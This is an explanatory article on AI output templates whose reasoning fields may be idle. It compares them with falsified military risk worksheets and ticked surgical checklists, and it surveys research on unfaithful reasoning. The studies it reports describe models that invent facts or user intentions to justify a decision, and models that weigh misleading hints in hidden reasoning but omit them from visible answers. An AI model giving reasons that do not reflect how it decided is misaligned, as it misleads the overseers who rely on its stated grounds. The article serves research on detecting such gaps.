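# Reasoning fields that AI systems fill in but do not use

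## What is a reasoning field, and when does an answer depend on it?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Organisations now use these models to help with decisions, such as grading an answer, checking a claim or proposing a plan. Many want the system to complete a template, a fixed output format with named fields, in which it records its assumptions, evidence or risk scores and then its recommendation. A reasoning field is meant to hold the grounds for the decision, while the decision field holds the recommendation, score or verdict.

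A model can fill every reasoning field with sensible text but reach its recommendation some other way, in which case correcting the reasons would not change the recommendation. The layout suggests that the recommendation came from the reasons, and the finished form looks the same whether or not it did.

Take an invented example. A logistics staff has to send a supply convoy from a depot to a forward base, and three roads lead there. The staff gives a language model the latest reports on the roads and gets back this form:

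| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The convoy moves in daylight; the weather stays dry; the bridge on route A can carry loaded trucks |
| Hazards, route A | One narrow bridge; no attacks in the past month |
| Hazards, route B | Two roadside bombs in the past week |
| Hazards, route C | Landslide debris; a single lane for six kilometres |
| Risk scores (1 = lowest, 5 = highest) | A = 2, B = 4, C = 3 |
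| Recommendation | Route A |

The instructions are to recommend the route with the lowest score. Route A has the lowest score, so the recommendation should be A. Anyone who knows the scores can use this rule to work out the correct recommendation, as long as no two routes tie for lowest.

### How a model fills in a form

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A page of output takes hundreds of these rounds. Each token can depend on the original request and everything the model has already written, but not on anything it writes later.

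Developers describe a template to the software as a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields, their order and the kind of value each may hold. At first they could only ask the model to follow the schema and check afterwards whether it had. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a stricter method, constrained decoding. The software converts the schema into a grammar, uses it after every token to work out which tokens could validly come next, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the schema for the route template allows only the whole numbers 1 to 5 as a risk score, the model has to write one of those numbers when it reaches the score for route A. It cannot write "moderate" or skip ahead to the recommendation. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, its model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with the constraint added. Anthropic's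 developer guide *Structured outputs* describes the same kind of guarantee for current Claude models.

The guarantee covers only the form of the output. The software removes invalid tokens, and the model's probabilities determine which of the remaining tokens it picks, so a 2 and a 5 are equally valid entries for route A. OpenAI's announcement warns that the values can still be wrong. According to OpenAI's current guide, the model must fill in every field and may invent content if the input is unrelated to the schema. So if the road reports don't mention route C, the model will probably still put something in that route's hazards field, unless the developer has allowed an empty entry.

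### Why organisations want the reasons first

In schema-guided reasoning, as developers call it, the model has to produce an explicit intermediate structure, such as a checklist, a rubric or a set of sub-questions, before it makes a decision. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) attributes the method's popularity to the control it promises, since practitioners expect to be able to inspect, edit and override the structure. A doctor who corrects a wrong entry in a diagnostic checklist expects the diagnosis to reflect the correction, and a teacher who changes one line of a rubric expects a new grade.

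Reasoning fields are also useful for record-keeping. dottxt, a company that makes structured-output software, recommends short evidence fields over free-running text because reviewers can scan them in seconds and firms can log, search and count them. But in the form it suggests, the model writes the label first, then the evidence, then a summary and a confidence level, so the evidence cannot have influenced the label. dottxt holds that limiting the number and length of the evidence snippets forces the model to ground its reasoning in the input, but the limits only ensure that the model writes one to three snippets of the right length.

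Other designers want the field purely for its effect on the entries after it. For example, *SEAR* (2026), a system that evaluates and routes requests to language models, puts a temporary reasoning field first in the schema and deletes it before storing the record. An organisation that wants a trustworthy record may therefore ask for much the same field as one that wants better answers, and the field can improve the answers without providing a trustworthy record.

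Armed forces have begun to experiment with forms of this kind. The US Army Research Laboratory built COA-GPT, a system that drafts courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes the system's template. For each plan, the model first writes an "overview" that must describe the strategy and explain why it is feasible, acceptable in its balance of cost and risk, suitable to the mission and different enough from the other plans. The model then names the plan and, last, writes a command for every friendly unit. In the terms above, the overview is a reasoning field and the commands are the decision.

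Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II, where a task force had to cross a river and seize an objective. They judged how well the commands worked by game points and the casualties on each side, but a plan could score well on all of these even if its commands did not depend on its overview. The human reviewers, however, saw the strategy description next to a map of the planned moves. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports that the laboratory has since taken COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment in California in July 2026. The template may have changed since then.

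DefenseScoop (2025) reported in March that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, had awarded the company Scale AI a prototype contract for a second programme, Thunderforge, with language-model technology from Microsoft. The first users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The contract announcement, which the trade outlet MeriTalk quotes, describes AI agents that simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". These public accounts do not specify which fields the output contains.

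### Load-bearing and idle reasoning

A diagram with three nodes can show the problem. One node is the input, which is everything the model receives, here the road reports and the instructions.

```
            reasoning field
             ↗           ↘
        input ──────────→ decision
              direct route
```

Along the upper path, the input shapes the reasoning, which shapes the decision. The lower arrow is the direct route, where the model goes from the input to the decision without using the content of the reasoning field. Nothing in a template blocks this route, because the model still has the road reports in its text when it writes its recommendation, along with any other cue in the request, such as a remark that the last convoy took route A.

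Reasoning is load-bearing when its content causally affects the decision, so that a relevant change in the reasoning changes the decision. It is idle when removing it, or changing it in relevant ways, would not change the decision. Suppose a planner scores routes, and the lowest score is best. Raising route A's score from 2 to 5 is a relevant change if it leaves route C with the lowest score, and a recommendation based on the scores would then switch to C. Lowering A's score from 2 to 1, or rewriting "narrow bridge" as "bridge with little width", is not relevant and should not change the recommendation. If it did, the recommendation would be unstable, which is a different fault from idle reasoning.

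It is impossible to tell from one completed form whether the recommendation depended on the reasoning fields. Scores of 2, 4 and 3 are consistent with a recommendation of A whether the model compared the scores or repeated the last convoy's route. The recommendation may also depend on some fields and not others. For example, it may depend on the scores but not the assumptions, and the hazards may affect it only through the scores.

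Many current models complicate the diagram by writing a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that precedes an answer, in a separate channel before they start on the visible template. This hidden reasoning may settle the recommendation before the model fills in the first field. The visible fields can then have no effect on the answer, even though the model did reason its way to it. Somov and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in the Qwen 3 models they studied to keep the comparison with other models fair.

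### Necessity and sufficiency

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) draws the same diagram for free-form chains of thought, with P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. It then divides the question into parts.

Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer. In their notation, this means H(A | C) is low, where H(A | C) is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains about the answer once the reasoning is known. A colleague who sees only the three scores and the rule, without the road reports, can still name route A, so the scores are sufficient.

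Reasoning is necessary if the answer depends causally on it, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. Testing this requires altering the reasoning and having the model answer again, because a transcript alone cannot establish it. A field can be necessary in this sense even if the model could have answered without it. A capable model could perhaps pick the safest of three roads directly from the reports, but the field is still necessary if the answer it gave depended on the field's contents. Necessity is a slightly weaker condition than being load-bearing. Suppose the recommendation switches to road B whenever anyone edits the scores, even when the edit gives road C the lowest score. The scores then affect the answer, but in the wrong way, so they are necessary without being load-bearing.

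Jia and colleagues add a third condition, completeness, which requires that the prompt provide almost no further information about the answer once the reasoning is known. They write this as I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose routes A and C tie at 3, B scores 4, and the request mentions that the colonel likes route A. If that remark breaks the tie and no field records it, the form is incomplete, even though its scores affected the answer by ruling out B.

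### Convincing reasons and real ones

Researchers usually discuss these questions in terms of faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning is one part of faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged their field to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the reasoning looks to a reader. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. That belief has legal consequences, so an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

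Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that human ratings of explanations should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. Better decisions by users do not show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the tool because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model decided.

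They also wanted to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation simplifies and so departs from the model's actual process on some input. They called for measures of how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts both the distinction and the graded view. The graded view suits reasoning fields well because a recommendation may follow the scores on most forms and ignore them on the rest.

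### Four properties of a completed field

A reasoning field can be complete, plausible or correct and still be idle. A reviewer can easily mistake one good property of a field for another. A field is complete when it has an entry of the required kind. This is a more clerical sense of "complete" than the one Jia and colleagues use. A field is plausible when a reader finds it convincing, and correct when its statements are true and the evidence supports its scores.

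Suppose the model enters "standard hazards apply" for all three routes, scores each one 3 and recommends A. Every field is complete, and the software accepts the form. But the rule can't choose among three tied scores, so the recommendation must have come from something other than the scores. It is still A after a planner lowers B's score to 1.

In a more polished form, the AI writes in the tone of a good staff officer that engineers reinforced a culvert on route A last month, and it gives the route a 2. The road reports mention no culvert. The recommendation came from a remark in the request that convoys normally take route A, and it stays the same when the planner changes A's score to 5. The reasoning is plausible but false, and the recommendation does not depend on it.

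Correct reasoning can also go unused, and this case is the hardest to notice because the form contains no error that could alert anyone. For example, every hazard may match the reports, the scores may be the ones an experienced planner would give, and A may be the safest road, yet the model recommends A only because the form lists it first. If the scores of A and B were swapped, it would still recommend A.

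Reasoning can be wrong even when the answer depends on it. If the model misreads a report, scores route B at 1 and recommends B for that reason, the convoy is in danger even though the decision depends on the field as it should. The staff can fix this by correcting the score, which would change the recommendation.

Writing the field can also help even when its particular content does not matter. Suppose the staff finds that the model picks the safest route more often when the template includes the hazard fields, but that pasting in the hazards from another day's form leaves the recommendation unchanged. Writing about hazards would have improved the model's choices whatever it wrote about routes A, B and C, so the improvement would not show that the recommendation depends on the specific hazards listed.

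*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) found that adding a reasoning field made some models more accurate in classification tasks. The closest evidence that a field can raise accuracy even when the answer often doesn't depend on it comes from Somov and colleagues. They used TabFact, a task in which a model checks a statement against a table. Having the models write a query over the table first raised their average accuracy from 0.41 to 0.49. The researchers then edited the queries and asked for the verdicts again. The verdict matched the query both before and after the edit in only about 22% of cases.

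That result suggests that the content was irrelevant but doesn't prove it. Many verdicts had failed to match the models' own queries even before anyone edited those queries, possibly because it is hard to work out a query's result without running it. After the edit, about 48% of verdicts matched the new query, so its content may well have had some effect. The size of that effect is a separate question from how much accuracy the field added.

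## How do people complete mandatory forms without using them to decide?

Military units, hospitals and intelligence agencies require staff to write down hazards, checks or assumptions when they make important decisions. Some people decide first and fill in the form to match. Others copy an old form, or tick boxes for steps that nobody took. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, but researchers have also compared surgical paperwork with video of the operations.

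### Choosing the risk rating first

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its 2021 report *Military Vehicles* (GAO-21-361) examines non-combat accidents involving Army and Marine Corps trucks, tanks and other tactical vehicles. The two services reported 3,753 of these accidents to GAO for fiscal years 2010 to 2019, and 123 service members died in them.

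Before a training exercise or field operation, Army leaders fill in a Deliberate Risk Assessment Worksheet, and Marine leaders fill in a similar matrix. For each task, they name a hazard, a control that reduces it and the steps for carrying out the control. On one Army worksheet, the hazard was unfamiliar terrain and the control was a ground guide, who stands outside the vehicle and directs the driver. Leaders also rate the risk of each hazard and of the whole event, on a scale from low or negligible to extremely high or critical.

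The rating determines who has to approve the event. In Marine Corps documents, a convoy of up to four vehicles on paved roads inside a base may need only a junior officer's approval. A convoy that lasts several days and covers more than 100 miles could need approval from the unit's executive officer or commanding officer. This lets senior officers stop or change the riskiest plans, but it also gives a busy leader a reason to prefer a low rating.

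Personnel told GAO that leaders had deliberately rated some training events as lower risk so that someone at a lower level could approve them. Leaders are supposed to use the hazards on the worksheet to determine the rating, which then determines who approves the event. A leader who games the worksheet chooses the approver first, then picks the rating that leads to that approver and lists hazards that fit it.

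Suppose the leader of a night convoy rates the risk "low" so that a lieutenant can sign the plan. Someone then points out that rain has washed away part of the road. The leader can add the washout to the hazards, name a ground guide as the control and leave the rating at "low". The hazard entries are idle, because a relevant change in them does not change the rating. The rating still has an effect, because it keeps the plan from going to the commander.

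Nobody knows how often this happens. GAO interviewed personnel from nine Army brigades and 11 Marine Corps battalions, which it chose partly for their accident numbers and the vehicles they operated, and it warns against generalising from them. Personnel from four of the nine brigades doubted that their units could use the risk process effectively. Their concerns included lack of time and a belief that some kinds of training carried little risk, so the figure doesn't show how many brigades lowered ratings.

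Some units have since required every assessment to cover at least a set list of factors, such as driver experience, distance, road surface and weather. In March 2026 the Marine Corps told GAO in an action plan that it had issued an order requiring a standardised risk assessment tool. A fixed list makes it harder to leave out the terrain, but a leader could still choose the rating first and fill in the list to match.

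Army officers have described the same habit with other forms. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), by two retired Army officers who work at the US Army War College, draws on discussions with scores of officers, from captains at training bases to former brigade commanders and staff in the Pentagon. It gives no rates either. Officers usually began by denying that they had ever sent in a false report, and it took about 20 minutes for hints to the contrary to emerge.

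Soldiers complete a travel-risk questionnaire before going on leave, which is meant to prevent deaths from causes such as lack of sleep. One officer agreed with that purpose but said soldiers click the answers they know will get their leave approved. Commanders also rated the readiness of partner forces, the local units they worked with. A colonel said these ratings dropped to red when a new American unit arrived and rose to green by the time it left. Wong and Gerras concluded that the ratings depended more on the American unit's stage of deployment than on what the partner force could do.

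### Copied entries and invented ones

GAO also heard that units reused old worksheets without updating details such as the type of vehicle or the hazards of the terrain. A worksheet written for trucks on a flat range might then be used for armoured vehicles in the hills. Its entries may have been careful and useful the first time, but they describe a different event. The leader may still have thought hard about the hills without writing any of it down, so an out-of-date worksheet is weaker evidence about the decision than about the paperwork.

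Junior leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan did something similar with storyboards, the PowerPoint accounts that headquarters required after each incident. One captain told Wong and Gerras that these covered everything from roadside bombs to a donkey falling off a mountain. After a couple of months, the captain was saving old storyboards and pasting from them whenever a similar incident came up, because the four hours between missions seemed better spent planning the next one.

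Officers often had more required work than time to do it. A 2002 War College study found that headquarters required company commanders to complete 297 days of training in the 256 training days available. Ten years later, the Army's Inspector General examined 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks within the cycle of preparing for deployment. Wong and Gerras argue that commanders could seldom admit to the shortfall, so they had to decide which tasks to do properly and which only to report as done.

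Officers call filling in forms this way "pencil-whipping". In one nine-man squad, the smartest soldier took an online course for all the others so that each got a certificate. A platoon sergeant just printed certificates with soldiers' names on them. People who felt uncomfortable visiting soldiers in off-post housing recorded the visits without making them, and officers routinely invented dates for counselling sessions, avoiding weekends.

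Most of these examples are false records of an activity, whereas every entry in an unused reasoning field may be true. The leave questionnaire and the partner-force ratings are more like such a field, since each is supposed to provide grounds for a decision or judgement that people have in fact reached some other way.

Wong and Gerras borrow the term "ethical fading" to explain how honest people come to do this. An officer may feel uneasy about signing for a counselling session that never took place, but the practice becomes routine after enough signatures, and phrases such as "checking the box" help hide what officers are doing. Pentagon staff knew that much of the data they received was wrong, and one admitted to sending in bad data earlier. Officers took more care over a report when they could see its purpose. One said requests for casualty evacuation were prompt and accurate because everybody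 understood what they were for.

### Comparing the paperwork with the operation

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a surgical safety checklist, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes, Weiser, Berry and colleagues (2009) reported in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population* that the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% after hospitals adopted it. Many health systems then made it compulsory. The checklist is mainly a list of things to do and confirm, so it is less like a reasoning field than a risk worksheet is. It is useful for research because an observer can watch the operation and check whether the record is true.

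Completed forms are often unreliable records of what people did. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, cite earlier studies that found significant differences between what staff reported and what observers saw. In their own study, they compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating room with the patients' electronic records. They counted an item on the local 28-item checklist as done if at least one member of staff said it aloud at the right stage. By that standard, teams completed an average of 47% of the items, while the records showed 89%. On average, only 76% of the people in the room stopped what they were doing for the checklist, so some may have missed even the items that a colleague read out.

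The 47% may be somewhat too low, because it doesn't count items that nurses checked silently. But the records also look suspiciously alike. In 31 of the 45, staff had ticked the same 12 of the 15 opening items, including the risk of heavy blood loss and whether the relevant scans were on display. Nurses who ticked the whole list in one go would produce records like these.

Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, observed 51 operations at a large Canadian hospital and found that nurses often ticked every box on the checklist before many of the steps had happened. One box confirmed a team debrief at the end of the operation. Nurses agreed that the debrief almost never took place, but the box was always ticked when they showed the researchers the screen.

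The hospital had made it difficult for nurses to answer anything but "yes". It wanted every chart complete, and nurses could receive an error for an empty box up to several weeks later, sometimes for a step they had not been in the room for. Surgeons led the checklist, but nurses had to vouch for it, and some were reluctant to challenge a surgeon who had skipped part of it. Nurses could enter "no", but the system highlighted the "yes" fields in red, and some nurses believed they had to choose "yes" to finish a chart. The hospital had to report only the percentage of operations in which teams performed the checklist, and at the time nobody audited the figure.

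An incomplete form does not always mean that people skipped the checks. In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, Bekos, Bodner-Adler and colleagues (2022) reviewed the charts of 103 gynaecological operations in Vienna. They found a checklist in 93% of the charts, which they counted as compliance, but only 22% of operations had one with every item ticked. The researchers had not been in the operating room, so they could not tell whether the team had skipped a check or the nurse had forgotten to tick it.

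Patients seem to fare better when staff complete the checklist. Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of the introduction of the WHO "surgical safety checklist" on in-hospital mortality*, studied the records of 25,513 adults. Bekos and colleagues quote the main results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference in the odds of death and a ratio below 1 means lower odds. The ratio was 0.44 for complete checklists, a 56% reduction in the odds. It was 1.09 for incomplete checklists and 1.16 for missing ones, but chance could explain why those two ratios differ from 1.

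Teams probably find it easier to finish a checklist during a planned operation on a stable patient than in an emergency, when the patient is more likely to die anyway. Urgency would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both the form and the outcome. A link between completed checklists and survival therefore doesn't show that ticking the remaining boxes saves lives. In the Vienna charts, all the patients who had surgery at night were unplanned admissions, a quarter of them needed a repeat operation, and 13% had no checklist. In the daytime nearly all the admissions were planned, and every chart had a checklist.

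A patient could also die before the checklist was finished, leaving it incomplete. Statistical adjustment can help with such problems only if the records capture the relevant differences. Van Klei and colleagues also asked whether the benefits in earlier studies came from completing the checklist or from a greater general awareness of safety.

### Do structured techniques change analysts' judgements?

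Intelligence analysts use forms that contain actual reasons as part of structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for working through a question. In a key assumptions check, analysts list the assumptions behind their view and question each one. In an analysis of competing hypotheses, they list every explanation they can think of, compare each with the same evidence, and look especially for evidence against the weaker ones.

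US agencies greatly increased their use of these techniques after the intelligence failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to catch common errors, such as looking only for evidence that supports a favoured view, and to let readers see how an analyst reached a conclusion. According to Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a 2004 law made the techniques mandatory. Yet when Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, one in three reported never using them. Use was related to training and to how much analysts valued the techniques, but not significantly to time pressure, which is surprising because many analysts complain that the techniques take too long.

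In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) looked for the techniques in finished intelligence reports. They found them in 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 8 of 20 papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and 4 of 14 products from the National Intelligence Council, though two of those four had only a box or an appendix. Reports that used a technique considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. The researchers did not check which reports turned out to be accurate, and they considered the sample too small for general conclusions.

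A finished report also does not show whether the technique affected the judgement. Artner and colleagues accept that in some cases analysts might have reached the same conclusions without it. They warn that the techniques are unlikely to help if they become "box-checking exercises". For example, an analyst who is already sure that a government will survive can list four assumptions, mark each as well supported and keep the original conclusion.

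Controlled experiments can test this by comparing people who use a technique with people who don't. The few that Artner and colleagues found gave mixed results. In a study from 2000, structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in another. In 2004 the Mitre Corporation, a research organisation, found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced the bias towards a favoured view only among participants with no professional intelligence background. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Defenders reply that predictive accuracy is the wrong test, because agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures.

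Reviewers disagree about whether devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view, works. The RAND team cites academic studies in which it did not reliably make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident. But Coulthart's review of the research found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy, brainstorming and analysis of competing hypotheses. In that review, weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and Coulthart's own small experiment with 21 graduate students had a similar result. If so, analysis of competing hypotheses may work mainly through weighing evidence, although its designers stressed looking for evidence against hypotheses. More recently, some cognitive scientists have doubted that the techniques reduce bias at all.

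Supporters can defend the techniques without claiming that they make analysts more accurate. Brainstorming may turn up a possibility that nobody had considered, and a list of assumptions lets a reader reject one and work out what would follow. Analysts and readers could benefit even if the main judgement stayed the same. But supporters also say that the techniques show readers how analysts reached their conclusions, and this is true only if the conclusions depend on the assumptions in the report. Otherwise a reader could disprove every assumption and the analyst would still believe the conclusion.

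### How staff and models differ

A language model filling in a template is in some ways like the nurses in Canada. The software accepts only a valid entry, much as the nurses' charting system pressed them to tick a box, and neither system checks whether the entry is true or whether anything depends on it. Reviewers who judge a form by how complete and sensible it looks encourage both staff and models to fill it in without using it. Developers may do the same when they train a model.

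The causes differ between people and models, though. The officers had too little time, some leaders wanted an easier approval, and the nurses wanted to stay out of trouble. Many of them knew that what they had written was wrong. A model can produce its recommendation directly, without using the risk scores and without intending to deceive.

Remedies for staff may therefore not work for models. Wong and Gerras want the Army to cut the number of requirements so that commanders, who have too few training days to meet them all, no longer have to choose which ones to fake. A model does not have that shortage of time, so a shorter template would not help it by saving time.

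Investigators can also rerun the same decision with a model, which they can't do with a person. Suppose a human planner gives route A a risk score of 2 and recommends it. An investigator could ask the planner to decide again with a score of 5, but the planner remembers the first answer, may want to defend it and can probably guess the purpose of the question. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by giving different forms to different groups, which shows whether the form changes decisions on average but not whether this planner's recommendation depended on that score.

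With a model, the investigator can restore the same road reports and instructions, change A's score to 5 and have the model write the recommendation again. The model has no memory of having recommended A. Its software may pick tokens partly at random, so the recommendation can vary even if the form stays the same. The investigator therefore also has to run the unaltered version several times to measure how often that happens.

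## Why would a language model write reasons it does not use?

The road reports may make the safest route obvious before a model writes anything about hazards. The model still fills in the hazards entry because the template requires it, but its recommendation may not depend on that entry. A model can also decide before it fills in the reasoning fields, by writing the decision field first or by working out the answer in hidden reasoning. And its training may have rewarded correct answers and valid forms without checking whether the answers depended on the reasons.

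### When the input already settles the answer

Researchers look for early decisions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. They train a small classifier called a probe to predict the model's final answer from the activations at a chosen point in the text. If the probe succeeds on activations from before the model has written any argument, those activations already contained information about the answer.

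In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. At each stage of the reasoning, the researchers predicted the final answer in three ways: by using a probe, by interrupting the model and making it choose an option, and by having another language model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the text had reached.

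On the general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced choice were accurate from the start, while the model reading the text could not identify the answer until much later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in one option stayed at 90% or above throughout. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe favoured option B from the first step, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

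Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how quickly the probe and the text reader improved as the reasoning progressed. A difference near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on general knowledge and 0.012 on the science problems, so the pattern depends heavily on the task. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. Some of the general-knowledge reasoning also seems to have been genuine, since backtracking and other changes of mind were about twice as common per step in the responses where the probe was not confident throughout.

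Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found an even earlier signal of whether a model would call a software tool, a choice closer to a recommendation. They trained probes on the activations of two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first token of reasoning. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case where the model called a tool above a random case where it did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test, and above 0.95 in three.

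They then tried to change the decision by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations to push the model towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, between 11% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model, the test and the direction of steering. Steering with numbers taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally wrote that it could not play music, but under steering it wrote that the user perhaps wanted the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100.

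Such rationalisations were common. On one test, two language models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those, they judged that the model had invented facts or user intentions to support the call. The model seems to have acted much like the officer who picks a convoy's risk rating and then finds hazards to match.

But the reasoning may still have affected the decision. The researchers kept steering the model while it wrote, so the steering may have changed the reasoning, which in turn changed the decision. On the same test, steering towards a tool call flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it reasoned first and only 29% when it did not. That difference is hard to explain if the reasoning had no effect.

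A successful probe does not always indicate a decision, either. A model that is about to write "route C" must carry information about route C in its activations, even if it is about to reject that route. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next candidate a model would name and for its final answer. In an artificial reasoning task, just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against about 18.6% by chance.

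Han, Kim and Jeon found the opposite with another model, Qwen3-8B, on general-knowledge questions, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next name. This supports Boppana and colleagues, who used the same kind of question. But Han, Kim and Jeon's two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so they could not tell which difference mattered.

Some decisions do form late. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can either act or abstain, reports AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning and 0.976 at the end. A baseline that used only the text scored 0.631.

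There is also direct evidence that models can act on what their hidden reasoning contains. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The expected name, here Einstein, normally appeared more than 99% of the time. When the researchers started the model's reasoning with a sentence such as "I should avoid Einstein", followed by a reason, the expected names appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the kind of reason. This shows that models do not always ignore their reasoning, but the inserted sentence nearly specified the answer. A risk score of 5 is a much weaker prompt to drop route A, because the model still has to compare it with the other scores.

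### Reasons that come after the decision

The order of the fields matters because a model writes from beginning to end. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for training models that manage mobile networks, gives the standard notation. Let x be the input, t the reasoning and y the decision. When the reasoning comes first, the probability of the whole output is

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t).

The model writes the reasoning from the input, then the decision from the input and the reasoning together. If the template puts the decision first, the same probability splits differently:

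p(y, t | x) = p(y | x) · p(t | x, y).

When the model writes the recommendation y before the reasons t, the probability of the recommendation given the input, p(y | x), does not depend on t. Correcting the reasons cannot change the recommendation, because the model has already written it. The reasons still depend on the recommendation, so a model that has just written "Route A" will tend to list hazards that make route A look acceptable. dottxt's label-first form has this weakness.

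Putting the reasons first allows the decision to depend on them. But in p(y | x, t), the decision y can still depend directly on the input x, and this direct route means that the reasoning t can be idle. *CRAFT* tries to guard against this by keeping a piece of reasoning only if the correct label can be recovered from the reasoning and the input together. That filter by itself would still let idle reasoning through whenever the input alone is enough to give the label.

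Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gives a small example of what can happen when a model states its conclusion first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. The model got this right in all 20 trials when a short prompt told it to work through the situation, task, action and result. It got only 0 and 6 out of 20 right with two versions of an interview-coaching product's long prompt, which contained the same instructions but also told it to lead with specifics. In one response the model began with "Walk" and then set out the reasoning correctly, including that the car had to be at the car wash.

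That response is a clear example of sound reasons written too late to help. But the study is weak evidence about the effect of order, because it used a single question and the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways besides the instruction to lead with specifics.

Hidden reasoning can bring back the same problem in a template that puts the reasons first. Call the hidden reasoning h. The model now writes in three stages:

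p(h, t, y | x) = p(h | x) · p(t | x, h) · p(y | x, h, t).

If h ends with "so I'll recommend route A", the model can copy that into the decision field regardless of what it wrote in the hazards and scores fields.

Several researchers have compared hidden reasoning with the visible text that follows it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 responses, the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young searched the hidden reasoning and the visible answer for words related to the hint.

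| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of the 10,506 responses |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

The share with the words only in the hidden reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The kind of hint also made a difference. In the visible answer, models often mentioned the professor but seldom mentioned that they were staying consistent with an earlier answer.

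These percentages are rough. Hidden reasoning usually runs to thousands of tokens, so it has many more chances to contain a word such as "source" or "pattern", and a visible answer can refer to a hint in other words. Some models might also have picked the same wrong option without the hint. Even so, the gap is large enough to be a problem for anyone who reads only the form. If a request mentions that the colonel likes route A, the model could weigh that remark at length in its hidden reasoning but discuss only bridges and landslides in the visible fields.

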